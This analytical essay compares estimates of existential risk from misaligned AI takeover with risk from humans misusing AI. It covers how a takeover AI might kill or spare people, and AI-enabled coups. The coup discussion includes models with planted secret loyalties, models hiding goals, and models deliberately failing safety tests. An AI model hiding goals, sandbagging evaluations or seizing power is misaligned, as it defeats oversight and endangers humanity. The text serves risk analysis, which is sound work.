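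One reader replied with estimates of 24% for takeover and 31% for all existentially bad outcomes, which leaves about 7% for misuse. In about half of the reader's takeover scenarios, many people go on to live reasonable lives. By these estimates, the chance of existential catastrophe is 24% from takeover and about 7% from misuse, but the chance of everyone dying is closer, at about 12% from takeover and 7% from misuse. The last figure assumes that every existential misuse catastrophe kills everyone.

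### A link missing from the 46%

Christiano's best-known figure is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

The 9% is the chance that more than half of humanity dies, but in this sum it becomes "additional extinction probability", with no allowance for survival and recovery. When a reader asked about his terms, Christiano said he had assumed the two probabilities were very similar, which he thought was close to true but wasn't sure. Yet in the same discussion he called the world reasonably robust against extinction, though not against takeover. That is hard to reconcile with assuming that nearly every such mass death would lead to extinction.

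Rodriguez's estimates put the chance of extinction at 1% to 10% even after a war that kills 90% of humanity. If r is the chance that one of Christiano's non-takeover disasters becomes permanent, his total should be

22% + 15% + (9% × r),

which is about 38% when r is 10%. The table shows what r does to the comparison.

| Where the chains stop | Takeover | War, terrorism and other causes | Ratio |
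|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover at loss of control, others when most humans are dead | 22% | 9% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Both when most humans are dead | 11% | 9% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Both at a permanent outcome, r = 100% | 22% | 9% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Both at a permanent outcome, r = 10% | 22% | 0.9% | 24 to 1 |

The mismatched comparison in the top row therefore overstates takeover's lead as a cause of mass death and probably understates its lead as a cause of permanent loss. Its ratio is right for permanent loss only if nobody ever recovers from the other disasters.

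There is a case for setting r above Rodriguez's range, because the technological change Christiano expects would make a second disaster more likely during the recovery. But this argument concerns a particular link, and the estimate should present it that way.

### Why an AI in control might kill people or spare them

Christiano thinks that human survival after a takeover depends mainly on whether the AI systems care about people at least a little. Ryan Greenblatt develops this idea in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, about 50% of people die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

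In his account, people could die in three ways. Killing them may help the AI win or keep power. After it wins, its factories and power plants may expand until the Earth is uninhabitable, perhaps because their waste heat boils the oceans. Or the AI may want people dead or altered beyond recognition, for instance because humans featured so heavily in its training that it acquired strange preferences about them.

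Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of extinction, although it is also the cause an AI could avoid with the least sacrifice. He thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expects to use the resources of many galaxies would lose less than a billionth of them by waiting. Even a faint preference for keeping humans alive might be enough for it to accept that loss.

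The preference could come from training or from trade. The AI might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing rival AIs or neglects such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

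Stronger motives are also possible, and some AIs might not want rapid growth at all. After allowing for both, Greenblatt puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that want people dead. Killing during the takeover itself adds another 5% in the cases where industry doesn't finish everyone off. These come to about 23%, close to his 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die, so total expected deaths are

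25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%.

He defines death unusually broadly, to include rewiring people's preferences without their consent and making digital copies of them that they would object to on reflection. Some of the people he counts as dead would still be biologically alive, so his figures are not fully comparable with a count of pandemic victims.

### Replies to Greenblatt

The most important estimate is the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little about people. One reader could not put that chance above 10% to 15%. If 12.5% replaces 85%, with the same allowance for motives that are too weak, the AI would have a strong enough motive to spare people in only one takeover in ten. Industrial expansion would then kill everyone in about 90% of takeovers by AIs that want to grow quickly.

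Other readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a little to keep them alive. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could mildly prefer that humans live and still prefer one more galaxy to the Earth, even if that galaxy is a billionth of what it will own. Greenblatt answered that by caring he meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This shows that such caring is possible, but his only example is humans, and the dispute is about how closely AI systems will resemble them.

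Readers thought Greenblatt underrated killing as a way for an AI to take over. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and a lethal virus would remove most of those threats. Greenblatt noted that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that mass killing early on could provoke a stronger response. But coup leaders usually want a population to rule and a world that will trade with them, and an AI may need neither, so the comparison with coups is better evidence about an AI that still depends on human workers than about one that has replaced them.

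Another critic expected either few deaths or nearly total extermination, with little in between. The critic argued that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, so an AI would have to either avoid provoking them or eliminate them. The critic compared this with fatal airliner crashes, of which about half kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill an intermediate share. The critic gave superintelligence a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%.

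The critic concluded that about 89% of people die if there is a takeover, which follows only if none of the 63% are takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 70%. A calculation like this can easily miss bloodless takeovers because their death toll is about the same as if there had been no takeover.

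Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In a comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and he seems to have raised his estimate of the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his other figures are unchanged, about a third of takeovers would end in extinction.

### The view that everyone dies

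Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much higher figure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They expect a superintelligence built in a rush to consume the Earth for resources to pursue some goal of its own. They don't claim certainty, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

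In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would learn to care even a little about humans from its training data. If it did, they think its other preferences would probably distort the result, much as people who love nature might still remove parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first. An AI that valued "free people getting what they want" might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. These examples illustrate their claim that an AI could care slightly about humanity in many ways, very few of which would lead to a future that people would like.

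This is a good argument against expecting a wonderful future, but a weaker one for expecting everyone to die. Several of the examples leave humans alive, either living permanently under 2020s values or as digital minds in a simulation. Greenblatt's broad definition would count some of these outcomes as death too, so the two sides agree more than you would think from their headline numbers. They still disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to leave existing people alone when doing so takes few resources.

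The good behaviour of current models doesn't settle how a much more capable system would behave. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a reason to doubt that advanced systems would pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behaviour now reveals fairly little about a system that is much smarter and has far more options. The test shows that a model can recognize the moral objection, but not what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

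The dispute over whether a takeover would kill everyone affects the comparison with misuse. If the chance of disempowerment is 5.4%, as Carlsmith estimates, about 37% of takeovers would have to kill everyone to match the 2008 survey's 2% extinction risk from engineered pandemics. Greenblatt's original figure was 25%, which gives a 1.4% chance of extinction through takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the share far above 37%. On either view, takeover is a larger extinction risk than misuse if the misuse figure is instead the much lower estimate based on past terrorism.

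Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, however, and Carlsmith's premises allow for less capable systems. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill during a takeover, because it would be harder for them to win without killing. It would also be harder for them to reach the last survivors, for the reasons RAND gave. A weaker AI might therefore kill more people while taking power but be less likely to cause extinction.

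### Whether losing control is an existential catastrophe

If many takeovers leave people alive, much of the case for ranking takeover first depends on Carlsmith's sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. After a takeover, systems with objectives that nobody intended would decide which of those futures happens. He grants that anyone optimistic about what such systems would do should expect a much smaller loss, but he doesn't share that optimism.

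Thorstad lists three ways to reject the premise. Someone might hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, expect our descendants to suffer, or think that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

These objections affect the comparison with misuse differently. Anyone who denies that future lives add value, or who expects those lives to be miserable, must also give less weight to extinction from a pandemic. The objection about replacements applies mainly to takeover, because a pandemic that killed everyone would not normally leave a flourishing successor. All three objections concern a future without humanity, and none settles how bad it would be for people to live on under AI rule.

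That depends on what people lose. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), separates three kinds of loss:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Not all power is illegitimate, and Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, including access to food, shelter and social ties.
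- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

Humans could lose control to AI and still live well. A wealthy AI might direct human labour by paying wages, which could leave people's daily lives no worse and perhaps better. Bales also imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. People could still flourish, but they would have no say in nearly everything that happened afterwards. The AI systems might allow this because they cared slightly about humans, or because humans had weapons that made seizing the Earth not worth the losses.

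Bales thinks the more radical forms of disempowerment require much stronger assumptions about AI. The systems would need goals so large in scale and duration that more resources would always help achieve them. To dominate people by controlling their labour, the systems would also have to be strong enough to overpower them, but not so strong that human work and resistance no longer mattered. He calls the existing arguments for such assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

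Thorstad cites Bales as arguing that many of these kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. This goes further than Bales, who mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be and leaves open whether the Milky Way case counts as disempowerment. But Thorstad's reading is reasonable as a judgment about the cases themselves, since few people would put working for an AI employer in the same category as extinction.

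Thorstad's larger point is that evidence that AI systems will seek some power is not evidence that they will seek enough to disempower everyone permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Someone who estimates the chance of any disempowerment and then weights it as though it were total is combining the probability of one outcome with the severity of another in the same argument.

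Mild disempowerment, in which people live comfortably under AI rule, could still lead to a worse form. Bales observes that people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions that affect it, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. The size of this risk depends on whether the AI systems' attitude to humans stays the same for centuries, and there is no evidence about that.

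### How much weight to give takeover

Let v be the share of the future's value that an average takeover destroys, where extinction without successors destroys all of it. Christiano's figures give takeover a weight of 22 × v and his other causes of mass death a weight of 9 × r, where r is the share of those disasters that become permanent. Takeover is the greater long-term danger if v is above about 4% when one in ten of those disasters becomes permanent, or above about 41% when all of them do.

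Yudkowsky and Soares would put v close to 100% even if people survived. They think ruining all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and they describe the surviving humans as confined to a terrarium. A v that high follows if value grows in proportion to the resources people can use.

Someone who counts only human lives on Earth would reach a very different answer. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives covers only Earth, and in Bales's Milky Way case, all of those lives could still be lived. It would be a mistake to use that figure to argue that such a takeover is as bad as extinction, because the loss is in the rest of the galaxy.

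Even on this narrower view, v would be above zero because some takeovers kill everyone. If 25% of them do, as Greenblatt originally estimated, and we give no value to AI successors or to human control itself, v is at least 25% and takeover has a weight of 5.5. The other causes would match that weight only if about 61% of their mass-death events led to a permanent loss, which is far above Rodriguez's range.

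## Human seizure of power with AI

Most of the misuse considered so far kills people, and it causes a permanent loss only if the survivors die out or never recover. Someone who uses AI to seize power, by contrast, wants lasting control over everyone else and could gain it while killing few people or none. The ruler would be human, but nearly all of humanity would still lose its influence over the future, as it would in an AI takeover. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends, as it does under AI rule, on what the ruler does with the power.

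### How a small group could stage a coup

A ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out policy and workers who keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

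AI systems could replace people who might refuse to help someone seize power. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. The robots would carry out some illegal orders, possibly including orders to support a coup. The army would not have to consist entirely of robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

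A coup could also come from outside the chain of command, if someone built AI systems with a secret loyalty. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys only him could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until systems with this loyalty control military robots. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The army would test the robots before using them, but its testers might miss the loyalty if the company that built the AI understood it much better than they did.

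The third danger is that a few people have the best systems to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers gradually gain power by using their company's next model without restrictions. According to Forethought, such a group could hack an army's robots or secretly build drones in its own factories. In 2025 no rule required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. California now requires risk summaries, but these might miss the danger because a model with a secret loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests.

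These three conditions make one another more likely. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI is better placed to plant secret loyalties, and an obedient AI workforce can plant them without human witnesses. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of all three occurring together. It would also be the wrong way to estimate the chance of a coup, because some routes to a coup need only one condition.

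Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. It thinks early work on countermeasures could make the risk very low. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers, auditors could look for secret loyalties, and governments could ensure that nobody commands enough robots to stage a coup. A powerful leader might remove some of these protections before attempting a coup, but that would warn others and give them a reason to resist.

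### How the chain compares with a takeover

| Link | AI takeover | Human seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers build AI that can overpower human institutions | The same |
| Control | The AI has goals that nobody intended | The AI obeys a small group |
| Attempt | The AI seeks power for itself | Someone in the group decides to seize power |
| Success | The AI defeats the people who resist | The group defeats the people who resist, probably in one country |
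| Reach | Control extends to the whole world | Control extends from that country to the whole world |
| Duration | People never regain control | People outside the group never regain control |

Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it can also give a would-be dictator AI systems that follow orders more reliably. A coup is possible even without good alignment. If an AI system only pretends to be loyal, its user might rule for a while before the AI takes power for itself.

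In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based partly on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People use AI as a tool today, but he argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. The AI will then behave much like one that chose the harmful goal on its own, "except for the very first bit". Many defences against the two also overlap. For example, a method for finding a hidden trigger that someone planted in a model might also find a model that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers.

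Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and outsiders might be unable to tell which. He thinks the size of the group often matters more than which of them is in charge. Openly available AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but it could also help people defend themselves against a state that would have powerful AI anyway.

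If Ngo is right, an attempt to seize power is about as likely to succeed whether a human or an AI system makes it, and the ranking depends mostly on how often each kind of attempt begins. This seems reasonable for the seizure itself but less convincing for what happens afterwards, because a human ruler grows old, usually wants some people around, and may care about them. An AI system might have none of these traits.

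Readers of *AI-enabled coups* had the same classification problem. In one of their examples, a coup leader believes he is in charge, but AI systems are using him for as long as a human figurehead is convenient in international politics. The AI systems will almost certainly end up in control. One could call this either a human takeover or an AI takeover.

A coup might also prevent an AI takeover. The original claim was that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human rule were only a tenth as bad as AI rule. One reader replied that, in that case, a coup that ended the race to build AI could be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. By this reasoning, such a coup would make things worse at Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% but better at Christiano's 22%.

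But the 22% is an average over many possible futures. If an AI system seizes a country and then hands it to the person who gave the order, alignment has probably gone well, so an AI takeover was already less likely in that future. A coup leader whom most people oppose also has to trust AI systems with weapons and cannot easily use people to supervise them, which gives a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over. A coup in one country might also leave the race with other countries as reckless as before.

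### From one country to the whole world

Carlsmith's 5.1% is an estimate of the chance that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, so it already includes the last two links in the table. Comparing it with the chance of a coup in the United States would make misuse look relatively more likely, because a coup is an earlier endpoint. Measuring misuse by the deaths from a pandemic has the same problem.

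Forethought argues that rapid progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over the others, so whoever seized that country might come to control the world. In 2025 it thought the United States was the leading country and China might take its place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that starts with a larger economy than everyone else but follows the same growth curve. If each economy grows by the same percentage every year, the leader stays the same number of times richer than the others, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, that multiple increases. The leading group might also secure scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others realize how important they are. Automated armies would add another danger, because a successful cyberattack could let the attacker command the enemy's weapons as well as disable them.

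In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2024), Martin is doubtful about conquest. An aspiring world ruler would need to be confident of winning a nuclear war. Martin thinks it relatively unlikely that one country could gain a lead equivalent to a century or more of military progress, since technology spreads and rivals catch up. Rivals would also have a strong reason to act before the lead became decisive.

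Much of this disagreement is about speed. Forethought expects that a single AI project could eventually do more of the thinking behind military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. At that pace, the project could conceivably gain a century's lead. But new weapons also need tests, materials and factories, and if these take years, other countries would have time to copy the designs or form an alliance.

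### Whether the regime would last

Chin compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 coup in Chile. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him. The military dictatorship lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands.

Regimes that seize power depend on people who can change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how security forces restrain a government. If the government does too much harm to the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual members can refuse particular orders. The threat of protests also restrains the government. AI could weaken all of these checks, because robots can replace the soldiers and an AI system might predict unrest and suppress it before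 it puts pressure on the government.

A ruler with enough AI workers could also ignore strikes and replace any ally who might become a rival. The regime could survive the ruler's death because AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals, and Martin mentions that future technology might extend the ruler's life. If the regime controlled the whole world, no foreign army could intervene.

Even so, Martin expects some dissent to survive. A highly centralized system might be fragile or collapse from internal corruption, and no past regime has come close to ruling everyone. He doubts that AI persuasion could make whole populations accept an ideology that is plainly against their interests. A regime might also become milder without falling, particularly if its founders cared more about security than about imposing an ideology.

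Past dictatorships are weak evidence of how long one backed by AI would last, because every past dictator needed human soldiers. But a permanent regime would need its AI systems to stay loyal through centuries of repairs and upgrades. Each new generation of systems could fail to inherit the ruler's goals, which might lead to an AI takeover that ends the dictatorship without returning control to people.

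Permanence is also a much stronger requirement than longevity. A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, a regime run by humans or by AI would need to keep reducing the annual risk.

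Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the leading country by 2070. To match Carlsmith's 5.1%, 51% of such coups would have to end in permanent control of the world. That would be true if the regime had a 71% chance of gaining global control and, if it did, a 71% chance of keeping it forever. The collapse that killed 90% of humanity needed the same 51%, but its estimated chance of becoming permanent was only 6% to 15%. We have no comparable estimates for coups. A coup leader would be trying to make the outcome permanent, while the survivors of a collapse would be trying to recover.

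### The Center on Long-Term Risk's scenarios

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), which summarizes Martin's work, ranks war as perhaps the most worrying kind of misuse. People have often used new technology destructively in war, and some of the relevant AI weapons may be feasible soon. The overview defines misuse to include reckless decisions as well as deliberate harm.

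In "The 60 Second War", the United States and China race to develop AI while competing over Taiwan. Their arms race ends in a brief war fought with drone swarms, biological weapons and advanced nuclear weapons. The population falls drastically, and the damage to the biosphere might make the Earth uninhabitable. The outcome is a global catastrophe, and it becomes extinction only if the damage also kills the survivors.

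In "Catalytic Conflict", a fault in a Russian AI monitoring system causes a false alarm during a military exercise. NATO strikes first, and the war escalates to drones and tactical nuclear weapons. The result is again a global catastrophe, and whether it becomes permanent depends on whether the survivors recover. This war is an accident, so it would not count as misuse if misuse has to be deliberate. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that automating military command could sometimes lower the danger by making decisions more precise.

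Five other scenarios end in oppressive rule, and in most of them that rule is global. Martin scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of 10 means the scenario would certainly be an existential catastrophe if it happened.

| Scenario | How the rulers gain power | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | China gains an AI monopoly and conquers other countries | 2 | 6 |
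| Silent Strings | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom in Security | Democracies adopt permanent surveillance to stop terrorism and rogue AI | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | A rich elite controls an automated economy | 6 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company uses aligned superintelligence to take over the world | 3 | 4 |

The last scenario is the closest to an AI-enabled coup. The company seizes power partly because it fears that a less careful competitor will build a misaligned AI. Martin doubts that many companies would be willing to do this, or could keep the plan secret. He rates the scenario's severity at only 4 because the rulers would probably value human survival and some resistance would continue.

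These scores express first impressions, and the plausibility scores assume a particular future in which AI has already transformed the economy, so a 3 does not mean a 30% chance. But there is a problem with ranking war first. Martin defines severity as the chance of an existential catastrophe, yet he rates war as "high" because it could kill as many people as a nuclear war or more. He rates totalitarianism as "moderate/high" on the condition that the regime is global and truly stable. He therefore judges totalitarianism by a permanent outcome but war by mass death. If he judged both by their permanent outcomes, war might no longer rank as more severe, although he would still consider it more plausible than most of the totalitarian scenarios.

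### An estimate that ranks misuse higher

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Both outcomes are permanent, and the estimate for misuse is about three times as high. The 8% covers only the near future, while the 2.6% has no deadline. Limiting the 2.6% to the near future could only lower it, which would widen the gap.

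The 2.6% is a product of five links. The critic gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that present training methods fail to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. There is then a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a serious warning, and an 80% chance that it is able to kill or disempower everyone:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 2.6%.

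The critic does not break down the 8%. As worded, it could include a war or engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and a dictator who uses AI to rule permanently. It probably includes human coups, since the critic endorses a statement by MacAskill that lists them among the other existential-level challenges.

Optimism about alignment explains much of the ranking. On the critic's figures, people have an 82% chance of building superintelligent agents and aligning them. If all the misuse happened in those futures, only about one in ten of them would have to go badly to produce the 8% risk from misuse. Someone less optimistic could reach the opposite ranking. Lowering the chance of success at each of the two alignment steps from 70% to 40% would raise the risk from misaligned AI to 10.4%. It might also lower the risk from misuse, because fewer people would have an aligned superintelligence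 to misuse.

Evidence about pandemics is relevant to only part of the critic's 8%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens is low largely because they expect some people to survive even a terrible epidemic. This reasoning doesn't apply to a coup, which can succeed without killing everyone or preventing people from rebuilding. If pandemics contributed 0.01 percentage points to the 8%, the total would be almost the same without them. Coups alone would match the 2.6% for misaligned AI if they made up about a third of the 8%.

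In a 2019 survey that Martin cites, researchers divided AI risk among several scenarios. Based on their median answers, they assigned about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other", and the rest to kinds of AI takeover. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

Takeover's lead in Christiano's figures can depend heavily on which kinds of misuse are counted. When one in ten of his non-takeover mass-death outcomes did permanent damage, takeover led by 24 to 1. That comparison left out the 15% probability he gives to other ways of irreversibly messing up the future, including a permanent dystopia. If people seizing power with AI accounted for 5 of those 15 percentage points, including them would cut takeover's lead to less than 4 to 1.
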